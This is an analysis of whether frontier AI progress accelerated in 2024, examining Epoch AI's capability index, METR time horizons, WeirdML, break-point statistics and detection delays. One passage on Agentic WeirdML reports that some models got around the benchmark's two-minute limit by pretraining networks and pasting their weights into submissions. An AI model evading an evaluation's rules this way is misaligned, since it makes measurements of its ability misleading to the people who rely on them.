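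For simplicity, Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model and every earlier one as non-reasoning, with seven exceptions. This version starts with GPT-4 because Epoch AI considers it the first frontier model in the standard index, so it leaves out models released before March 2023.

The later rate is well supported. The reasoning records stay within about two points of their fitted line for 21 months. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee later gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which is about the line's value for mid-September 2026, although the fit did not include that model. The index shows no sign of a further acceleration or a slowdown in 2026.

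The earlier rate again depends on GPT-4. In the new data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, released nearly a year later, scores 126.5. A line through all 10 non-reasoning records rises by 6.4 points a year. It rises by 9.5 if it starts from the weaker June 2023 version of GPT-4, and by 10.8 without GPT-4. Reasoning models improved faster than any of these rates, but the speed-up falls from 2.2x to 1.5x with the June version and to 1.3x without GPT-4. Much of the difference between the two groups therefore comes from the slow year after GPT-4. Non-reasoning models had already begun to improve quickly in the spring of 2024, before the first reasoning model came out.

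The two versions of the analysis give different dates for what may be the same change. The 90% interval for the kink ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. That does not necessarily rule out reasoning models as the start of the acceleration, because a kinked line has to be continuous and the September 2026 lines are not. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning one. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. Fitting a continuous line to a jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth can therefore place the kink in the spring.

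## METR's time horizons and the choice of start date

METR's time horizons also point to faster progress from 2024, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the trend line's start date. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the full series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

### From task successes to a trend

METR tests AI models on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for most tasks this is the geometric mean of the times of people who completed them, and for the rest it is an estimate. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

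*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *β* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is *h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*). Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

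METR fits the trend to models that were state of the art at release. It does not measure every candidate, because an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the models without a published horizon in 2026.

### Three start dates

*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR remeasured 14 models on the new suite, 11 of which count as state of the art. None of the 14 came out before 2023, so the full series still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The table gives METR's doubling times with their 95% intervals. Yearly growth is calculated from the new doubling times, and the last count assumes that both GPT-4 versions from 2023 are among the 11.

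| Start of the fit | Doubling time in days, old suite | Doubling time in days, new suite | Growth per year, new suite | Frontier models, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 3.6x | 14 |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 6.9x | 11 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17x | 9 |

METR published no interval for the fits to data since 2024, which include the fewest models. The intervals it did publish come from resampling tasks and attempts, so they reflect measurement error but not chance variation in which models developers released.

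The interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days on the old task suite but not on the new one. The revision lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. For the same models and release dates, the doubling time from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 188 days on the old suite and 148 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

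Restarting the fit in 2024 amounts to an informal break test. The new line has its own level and slope, and the analyst also chooses its start date, so it is as flexible as the second of two unconnected lines. A formal test would adjust for the extra parameters and the search over dates, but a table of doubling times does not. The 2023 start is easier to defend because the new measurements begin then, whereas the 2024 bend was already being discussed when METR calculated the fit from that year.

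*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's first paper on time horizons, reported a seven-month doubling time as its main result and noted only that growth might have accelerated in 2024. The faster rate, a doubling every three to five months, was then based on about six models.

Doubling times fitted from different start dates will differ somewhat even without a break. Suppose the horizon always doubled every 196 days and nine models spread over 18 months scattered around the trend by a factor of about 1.3. Then 95% of fits to those nine models would give a doubling time between roughly 150 and 290 days. The 89-day figure is far outside this range, so independent scatter is unlikely to explain it. Errors shared by several models are harder to rule out, because every model attempts the same tasks.

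The 2024 start also comes near the end of a flat stretch. On the new suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version had 3.6. GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, reached about 5 minutes, so the horizon grew only about 1.4-fold in 14 months. It then grew 64-fold in 18 months, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 93 days. The ECI also hardly rose in the year after GPT-4. In both series, the estimate of the earlier growth rate depends on how much of the flat stretch the fit includes.

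### Epoch AI's kink and the weight of the last model

Fitting a kinked line gives a much smaller acceleration. Epoch AI analyzed METR's old estimates with the method it had used on the ECI, and found that the slope on a log scale, and so the number of doublings a year, rose by 40% in October 2024.

Refitting Epoch AI's copy of the data closely reproduces this, using 14 of the 15 record holders and leaving out Claude Opus 4.1, which GPT-5 overtook after two days. The best-fitting kink is in early October 2024, when the trend speeds up by 45% (43% if Opus 4.1 is included) and the doubling time falls from 199 days to 138. METR's own fit since 2024 on the same suite gives a doubling time of 109 days, but METR counts 17 state-of-the-art models. One difference is GPT-4o, which is not a record holder in Epoch AI's table because the table dates the version METR tested to November 2024, when it was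 far below the record.

The results below are also recalculations. The F statistic for the kink is 10.1, above the 5% critical value of 4.8 for a date fixed in advance. Correcting for the search over dates with the same version of Davies's bound used for the ECI gives a p-value of at most about 0.04.

That result depends largely on the last model, Claude Opus 4.5. The next table shows the results with the kink fixed in early October 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 set to either end of its published interval.

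| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time before the kink | Doubling time after it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 minutes | 197 days | 169 days | 17% |
| Left out | 199 days | 147 days | 35% |
| 289 minutes, as estimated | 199 days | 138 days | 45% |
| 1,225 minutes | 203 days | 108 days | 88% |

Without Opus 4.5, the bound on the p-value rises to about 0.14, even when the search can choose a new date. The earlier rate barely changes in any row because the older models determine it.

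The results also depend on the release date used for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI's table dates it to September 2023, after GPT-4, so a running maximum excludes it. The ECI data date it to March 2022, which makes it a record. Using the earlier date leaves the speed-up at about 45%, but moves the best break date to mid-September 2024 and raises the bound on the p-value to about 0.07.

### METR's correction and other ways to fit the curve

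In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fits. The program had penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth at both ends of the series. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

The estimated doubling time since 2023 also changed. It was 131 days in January and, according to the *AGI Progress Journal*, 123 days (95% interval 100 to 149) on 20 February, after METR had added Opus 4.6 and other new models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the correction then lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and puts the doubling time on METR's corrected fit at about 129 days (104 to 158). These changes are small compared with the gap between the doubling times estimated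 from the 2023 and 2024 start dates.

The same METR post tried other reasonable analyses. Most of them lower the 50% horizons of the newest models. The figures for Opus 4.6 show the effect at its largest:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit after the correction | 12 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
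| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Removing a model's failures on easy tasks makes it look less capable here, which should not happen. It happens because those failures flatten the fitted curve, and there are few very long tasks to keep the curve low at the other end. The estimate drops on private tasks mostly because they exclude a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those public tasks.

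The adjustment for task lengths addresses a bias that is larger for the longest tasks in the suite. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within about 3x of the true length, and 80% of estimated lengths were within 4x, so the lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated. To estimate the effect on the horizons, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result is very uncertain. For models before Opus 4.5, the adjustment made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon, so this error would bend the trend upward only at its end.

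These errors can greatly change the estimated speed of recent growth without removing the acceleration. The horizon doubled about every 89 days between GPT-4o, at 5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. With the lowest value in the table, it doubled every 106 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which corresponds to doubling times of 106 to 66 days. Even the slowest of these rates is much faster than doubling every 196 days.

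Errors that affect all tasks equally do less harm. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by the same factor of 2.3, which would not change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, long tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, and the measured trend would be too slow near the end.

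### The ceiling of the task suite

None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The task suite reached its ceiling of about 16 hours just when new models might have shown which trend was right. Starting from Opus 4.5, the horizon would pass 16 hours in April 2026 if it doubled every 89 days, and in October if it doubled every 196 days. For Opus 4.6, the two rates imply horizons of about 9 and 7 hours, and its interval contains both. A model near or above 16 hours appeared by May, which favours the faster trend, but the suite can no longer show by how much.

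METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful. An acceleration on tasks that a program can score may therefore not extend to other work. Longer tasks should raise the ceiling on measurable time horizons, but the January revision showed that a change of tasks can by itself alter the estimated growth rate. Analysts therefore need to measure older models on the new tasks before comparing periods.

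### What changed in 2024?

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* presents the common explanation that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 caused the faster growth. Participants in a forum discussion of the METR data disputed the timing. One participant fitted a kink around February or March 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the series, until September, and several non-reasoning models already appeared to lie on the faster trend.

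Participants considered other causes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, seemed too early to be the cause, since OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT in 2022. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers fits better, because developers could have used it before they released models that write out long chains of reasoning. Some participants suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and was unusually good at programming, was trained this way. Others pointed to more programming data or better data cleaning. None of these proposals has a disclosed date on which several leading developers changed their methods.

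The date of the kink is too uncertain to rule out a kink at o1's release. When the participant refitted the data thousands of times, leaving out a random 20% of the models each time, the median estimate was late April 2024, and 5% of the estimates were at or before the start of 2023. Because these samples share most of their models, their spread understates the uncertainty. In the refit of Epoch AI's data, a kink at the start of April 2024 has a residual sum of squares of 0.122, compared with 0.098 for a kink in October. By the usual approximation, both dates would be inside a 95% interval.

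The same participant fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and took the steeper line for reasoning models as good evidence that those models caused the change. But almost all of the reasoning models are newer, so splitting the data this way is nearly the same as splitting it by date. Any other change in 2024 would produce a similar picture.

Using human time as the scale may also account for part of the bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how human time converts into difficulty for AI on METR's tasks. The conversion is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed most of the flat part in 2024, so steady improvement would have looked like an acceleration.

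This cannot explain the whole change, because growth stayed fast above 30 minutes. The horizon doubled every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) to Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). It doubled about every 220 days below 2 minutes, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. If the conversion has the same slope in both ranges, ability improved faster in 2025 than before 2022, although the earlier rate rests on very few models. The flat part also makes the lack of progress after GPT-4 more surprising, since gains should have been easy there.

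An acceleration in 2024 would matter for forecasts that tie capability to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In its model, which treats compute as the bottleneck in research, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. If horizon growth sped up in 2024 while compute growth did not, something other than compute growth was driving horizons, and the two growth rates are no longer proportional.

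### Three models before ChatGPT

METR's fit to the data since 2023 gives a doubling time a third shorter than the fit to the full series. The horizon hardly grew in the first 14 months of that period, which starts with the first frontier model after ChatGPT. The fast growth came later, but the fit applies a single growth rate from the beginning of 2023, so it could easily be mistaken for evidence of a break in 2022.

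From 2019 to 2022, the series contains only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with horizons of about 2, 9 and 36 seconds on the old suite. With the dates used above, growth was about 10x a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3, 2.2x from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, and 9x from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Only the last step spans ChatGPT's release, and it is slower than the first.

METR did not test these three models on the new suite, partly because doing so would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The GPT-4 versions scored lower on the new suite, so the older models might have too. If so, the early values in the combined series are too high relative to the later ones, which makes early growth look too slow and a break after 2022 look more likely.

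If GPT-3.5 is dated to March 2022, a trend with a kink at ChatGPT's release has time horizons growing 3.3x a year before the release and 4.6x a year after it. The F statistic for the kink is 3.0, below the critical value of 4.7 for a break date fixed in advance. With Epoch AI's date for GPT-3.5, only two models remain before the break, and F falls to 1.1.

Changing the estimate for GPT-2 alone can reverse the result. The interval for that estimate runs from practically zero to about 8 seconds. If GPT-2's time horizon were 8 seconds, growth would rise from 2.5x a year before ChatGPT's release to 4.8x a year after it. If it were 0.3 seconds, growth would fall from 5.3x to 4.2x.

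## Eight curves fitted to four measures of capability

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predict new models on four measures of capability. Curves that speed up predicted better than a straight line on three of the measures, but the straight line was best on the fourth, WeirdML V2. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the first three, but several smooth curves did nearly as well, so the results do not show when or how progress sped up.

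### The four measures

One of the measures is the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a single score for GPT-3.5. Another is the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the new task suite.

The third measure is a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME school competition, and results from the MathArena site. Epoch AI used the same S-shaped curve as the ECI but fitted it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, so each question has its own difficulty and slope. It then rescaled the results to match the ECI's two fixed scores.

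WeirdML V2 tests whether a model can write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. One task is to identify a shape from 512 points, some of which are noise. According to htihle's *WeirdML*, there are 17 tasks, and a model can submit code five times for each. The code must finish within two minutes on a single graphics chip. Epoch AI converted the accuracies into an index after adjusting for guessing and for the highest achievable score. If guessing gives 20% on a task and the maximum is 90%, an accuracy of 55% counts as 50%.

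Epoch AI prepared four datasets for each measure: models that set a record at release, numbered main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a daily maximum, and a daily interpolated series. It says its main conclusions hold for all four. But three of the four use the same record-setting models, so only the main releases can show whether the conclusions depend on the choice of models.

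### The eight curves

In the equations below, *t* is the number of years since the first model in the series.

| Curve | Equation | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Reasoning split | one straight line for each type of model | constant within each type |
| Piecewise linear | a straight or kinked line, whichever has the better BIC | changes at the kink, if there is one |
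| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises by the same amount each time *t* doubles |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | rises at a pace that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b* exp(*ct*) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

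The time-horizon data are logarithms, so the straight line means that time horizons grow exponentially. The exponential curve means that their doubling time keeps shrinking.

The five smooth curves can speed up or come close to a straight line, but they are not designed to slow down. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown.

### Predicting the next six months

Ordinary cross-validation omits some models and predicts them from the rest, including later ones. A curve can do well on this test by interpolating between its neighbours and still be poor at forecasting. Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation instead, which predicts each model only from earlier ones:

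1. Fit all eight curves to the early part of the series.
2. Use each curve to predict the models released over the next six months.
3. Calculate the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error.
4. Add the next observation to the early part and repeat.
5. Average each curve's errors over all the rounds.

The first fit used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose these dates so that each curve had at least four or five points. It had chosen six months as the main test period in advance, which prevented it from picking whichever period gave the most striking result. It also calculated errors for the next model alone and for periods of three, nine and twelve months.

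In the record-setting and main-release series, a month with five releases would count five times as much as a month with one. Epoch AI therefore also calculated the errors on daily values interpolated between releases. These two series each have two sets of errors and the two daily series each have one, which makes six comparisons per measure and 24 in all.

These comparisons are far from 24 independent tests, because the 22 months from June 2024 to the report's publication contain fewer than four separate six-month periods. For WeirdML, there are fewer than three.

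### Which curves are close to the best

To test how much each ranking depended on particular data, Epoch AI removed one model at a time and compared the curves again. In the daily series, it removed a continuous 10% of the data instead. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. In a series of 17 models, each trial is 5.9% of the total, so a curve qualifies if it beats the winner in just one trial. Even so, a curve could miss the list when a slightly different run of releases would have made it the winner, because removing one model barely changes the data. The average of 17 independent values, for example, varies only about a quarter as much when one value is removed as it does between new samples.

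On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the best-performing set included several curves that speed up. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate for any of these three measures.

### What the reasoning label adds

The reasoning split has an advantage over the other curves because the analyst specifies which models belong on the second line. Nobody could have made that division in early 2024. Epoch AI's first fits for the ECI and time horizons end before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and Epoch AI does not explain how it used the split to make predictions at that stage.

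The boundary between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also partly a convention. Epoch AI's September 2026 follow-up puts the cutoff after GPT-4.5, which makes GPT-4.1 a reasoning model even though it does not reason before answering. This did not affect the record-setting models. In the follow-up's scores, non-reasoning models set every record up to June 2024, and reasoning models set every record from o1-mini onwards. Dividing this series by type is therefore the same as putting a break on 12 September 2024. The reasoning split fits two unconnected lines with a break date chosen in hindsight, while the piecewise line's break date had to be estimated from the data available at the time.

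The next table shows the six-month test repeated on those scores, with Epoch AI's older score for GPT-3.5 added. The results are recalculations, not Epoch AI's own figures. Each row gives the prediction error in ECI points after fitting the records up to the named model. The last column gives the error for a straight line fitted to the five latest records, which needs no labels.

| Last model in the fit | Straight line | Quadratic | Reasoning split | Latest five records |
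|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.9 | 4.9 | – | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 9.3 | 9.3 | – | 10.5 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 9.4 | 7.2 | – | 2.1 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 4.5 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 4.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
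| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Average of the last six rows | 5.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The first three rows have no figure for the split because fitting a line to reasoning models requires at least two of them. In the last six rows, the split does best on average, as Epoch AI found. But the line through the latest five records is almost as good, so most of the split's advantage over a single straight line comes from ignoring older models, which an analyst could have done without knowing what a reasoning model was.

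The quadratic is much more accurate in the forecast made after o1, when the reasoning line is fitted to only two models and rises by 23 points a year. The quadratic does worse in later forecasts because it keeps accelerating while the records follow a nearly straight line. Fitted to the records up to GPT-5 Pro, the quadratic predicts 174 points for early September 2026 and the reasoning line predicts 163. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166. A steady, faster rate has therefore predicted the ECI better than continuing acceleration, although the rows overlap heavily, with GPT-5's score counted in three of them.

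None of this shows that reasoning caused the faster rate, because developers changed other things over the same few months.

### WeirdML's straight line

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML shows no acceleration because models get few attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It adds that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

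*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's author, reaches a similar result with a different method. It uses language models to estimate how long each task would take a human researcher, then calculates time horizons as METR does. A single line fitted to ten record-setting models gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. The author sees no kink in 2024 but calls this "not very significant" because there are so few earlier models. The human times are also doubtful, because the language models' estimates were 3 to 8 times higher than the author's own for the three tasks the author estimated.

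Only three of the ten models came out before the first reasoning model, and their horizons do not show the slow start seen in the other measures. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later, doubling about every 5 months. It then more than tripled in three months with o1-preview. From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 6.5 months. There may have been a jump with the first reasoning model, but growth does not seem to have been faster afterwards.

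The choice of GPT-4 version could explain part of the difference. The WeirdML series starts with the June 2023 version, while the flat year in the ECI record starts with the stronger March version. On the ECI, progress to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 3.0 points a year from the March version and 7.9 from the June version. A series that leaves out the March version would therefore show much less acceleration in 2024 on any benchmark.

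Some evidence supports Epoch AI's explanation about tools. In *Agentic WeirdML*, htihle reports that letting models explore the data and test code before submitting raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 84.9% to 88.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 76.4% to 87.9%, so the usual rules do hold these models back. On some tasks, both models got around the two-minute limit by training a network beforehand and pasting its weights into the submission, though it is unclear how much this helped. To show that the rules hide an acceleration, someone would have to test older models in the same way and find that they gain less from the tools.

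### Three measures with one possible flaw

Agreement between the three measures would be stronger evidence if they were independent. They test many of the same models, so an unusual model such as GPT-4 can affect all of them. They also overlap in content. By September 2026, Epoch AI's list of benchmarks in the ECI included METR's time horizons, WeirdML V2 and most of the tests in the mathematics index. The April version of the ECI may not have included all of these.

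Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the three measures could also share a measurement error. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models.

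The ECI allows for different slopes but assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. If that assumption is wrong, adding steeper benchmarks could have changed how much improvement a point represents. The new benchmarks could also shift what the index measures towards the skills reasoning models are best at. Either way, steady progress could look like an acceleration.

Lewis finds that the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as the older ones without the small penalty on large values in Epoch AI's fit, and 1.5 times as steep with it. If the larger difference is the true one, the penalty could make steady progress appear to speed up by a factor of about 1.3 (2/1.5). That is well below the 1.9x Epoch AI estimated for the ECI in its earlier study. For the objection to hold, the wrong curve shape or the shift in skills would have to explain the rest.

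METR's tasks also fall into two main kinds. The easiest quarter or so are single short actions, such as choosing the right file, and most of the others are longer programming projects. If a project requires 20 actions in a row and a model succeeds at each with probability 0.90, it completes the project 12% of the time. At 0.95, it completes the project 36% of the time. A small gain in reliability therefore makes a much larger difference on projects than on single actions. According to Lewis, progress on METR's suite speeds up at about the point where the leading models have mastered the short actions and started on the projects.

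The mathematics index also combines an older benchmark, MATH Level 5, with newer ones that have steeper slopes. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, so it should have no seam between older and newer benchmarks, and it shows no acceleration. This fits Lewis's argument, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation about tools and the shortage of early data.

Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive". The newer benchmarks may really be more sensitive, and the index could be handling them correctly if so. Most testing has also been on recent models, which score close to 100% on many older benchmarks, and this can make those benchmarks' slopes look lower than they are. Lewis did not refit the ECI on older or newer benchmarks alone, because the data would have been even sparser and noise might have hidden a real acceleration.

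Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. It infers that progress sped up in these fields but may not have elsewhere. Lewis's objection casts doubt on the size of the acceleration even within these fields. Testing old and new models on one fixed set of tasks, hard enough to challenge the newest but not so hard that GPT-4 fails them all, would help to decide between the two views.

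### No test of 2022

Epoch AI measures the speed-up it reports against a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. WeirdML has no models from before mid-2023 because earlier ones could not read enough text at once to attempt the tasks. GPT-3.5 is the only model in the ECI series from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Epoch AI advises caution with scores that old. We cannot estimate a slope from one point, so we cannot tell from this series whether progress was slower before ChatGPT.

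More early data would not have been enough, because the cross-validation evaluates only predictions for 2024 and later. Suppose one curve bends in November 2022, another has the steeper slope throughout, and the two coincide from 2023 onwards. Their predictions for 2024 and later would be identical, so cross-validation could not distinguish them.

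## How soon an acceleration can be detected: simulations and Anthropic's 2026 tests

The analyses so far examined past accelerations. Anyone monitoring AI progress also needs to know how soon a new one can be detected. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulations. Their rule detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulated series with no change. In 2026, Anthropic and METR made similar slope comparisons for Anthropic's models and estimated that progress had become 1.7 and 1.9 times as fast.

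### Planting an acceleration

The simulations work as follows:

1. Scatter artificial AI models at random over a period, for example 600 models from 2020 to 2030.
2. Give each a true capability that follows a kinked line plus random error. In the main example, the slope doubles at the start of 2027.
3. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the original rate.
4. Test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discard scores below 5% or above 95%.
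5. Estimate the capabilities from the scores alone, with the method behind the ECI.
6. Fit a kinked line to the frontier models, estimating the date of the kink as well, and raise an alarm if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

Ho and colleagues simulated accelerations of 2x, 4x and 8x. With moderate noise, the rule detected a 2x acceleration within two to three months when it affected all models. Detection took somewhat longer when only a quarter of the models accelerated (a tenth, according to the appendix). The difference is small because a few fast-improving models are enough to raise the frontier.

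The simulated frontier has many more records per year than the real one. With the paper's example values for the number of models, their scatter and their growth, roughly 11 to 16 models a year would set a record before the acceleration. The ECI frontier had 17 records in four years, or about four a year. A two- to three-month delay in the simulation therefore corresponds to a longer wait in practice.

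### What an alarm is worth

The false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the rule never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as probable with an acceleration as without one. An alarm would therefore raise an initial 10% probability of an acceleration to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the rule alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

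They also ran the rule on real data from 2023 onwards. The best-fitting kink was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their scale. This is a 1.95x acceleration, just under their 2x threshold. When they added about 100 benchmark scores from earlier years, including data from before ChatGPT, the estimated acceleration fell to about 1.7x and the estimated break moved to mid-2024 rather than back to 2022.

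A threshold of 2x is a poor choice for detecting a 2x acceleration. If the true ratio is exactly 2 and the estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, half of them will fall below the threshold however long the analyst waits. A threshold of 1.5x would eventually detect nearly all such accelerations, but it would also produce more false alarms in the first few months.

### Early detection against false alarms

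The length of the wait can be approximated with a formula. Suppose an analyst knows the earlier trend and the date of the possible kink. Let *d* be the increase in the slope, σ the scatter around the trend, and *r* the number of frontier models a year. The time needed to detect the change is then about

delay = [3σ²*Z*² / (*rd*²)]^(1/3)

where *Z* depends on the false-alarm rate and on the chance of detection the analyst wants. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, *Z* is 2.93. The table applies the formula to a rise from 8 to 16 ECI points a year, with a scatter of 2 points.

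| False-alarm rate | Delay with 4 records a year | Delay with 16 records a year |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 5.9 months | 3.7 months |
| 14% | 7.7 months | 4.8 months |
| 5% | 8.9 months | 5.6 months |
| 1% | 10.2 months | 6.4 months |

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 38% to 5% delays detection by about three months at the rate of releases in the ECI frontier. The delay is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of records a year, so halving it would take eight times as many records. The real delay is longer than in the table, since the analyst also has to estimate the earlier trend and the break date.

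The formula closely matches one of the simulation results. An eightfold increase in noise should lengthen the delay by a factor of 8^(2/3), or 4, and Ho and colleagues found a factor of 4.1. But a 4x acceleration should take only about half as long to detect as a 2x one, and in their simulations it took nearly as long. Perhaps they raised the threshold along with the planted acceleration. Or many of the early detections may have been chance alarms, which would come equally early whatever the size of the acceleration.

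Repeated checking raises the false-alarm rate further. If an analyst ran a 5% test every month and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%. Successive tests share most of their data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%. Sequential tests, which Ho and colleagues suggest for future work, set stricter thresholds to account for the repeated checks. Online Bayesian detection instead updates a single posterior, but it relies on a prior for how often breaks occur.

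### Looking for a 2022 break in 2023, in 2024 and now

An analyst watching the ECI frontier in 2023 could not have detected an acceleration after ChatGPT, because GPT-4 set the only new record that year. The record then barely rose until the spring of 2024, so the analyst would have seen a slowdown, if anything.

Training compute allows a better test because more models predate the release. The earlier comparison of 42 leading language models gave a 95% interval for the change in yearly growth. The next table estimates how wide that interval would have been at different times, assuming the later models were evenly spaced and had the same scatter throughout.

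| Data available up to | The 95% interval runs from the estimated ratio of growth factors divided by this number to the ratio multiplied by it |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | about 130 |
| End of 2023 | 7 |
| End of 2024 | 2.3 |
| July 2025 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited data after ChatGPT | 1.6 |

If ChatGPT's release had doubled the slope on the log scale, compute growth would have risen from 4.6x to about 21x a year, a ratio of 4.6. An analyst would probably have missed this change at the end of 2023, but would very likely have detected it a year later. A finding of no acceleration in 2023 would therefore have been weak evidence against such a doubling. The same finding now rules out a doubling that began at the release, although a delayed effect would have taken longer to detect.

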